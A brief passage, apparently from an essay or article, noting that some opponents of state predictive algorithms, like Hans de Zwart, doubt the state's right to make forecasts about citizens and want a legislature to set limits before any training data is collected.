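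No trial would satisfy some opponents, because like Hans de Zwart they doubt that the state has the right to make such forecasts about its citizens. They will want a legislature to decide what the state may do to a person because of a forecast before anyone collects training data.
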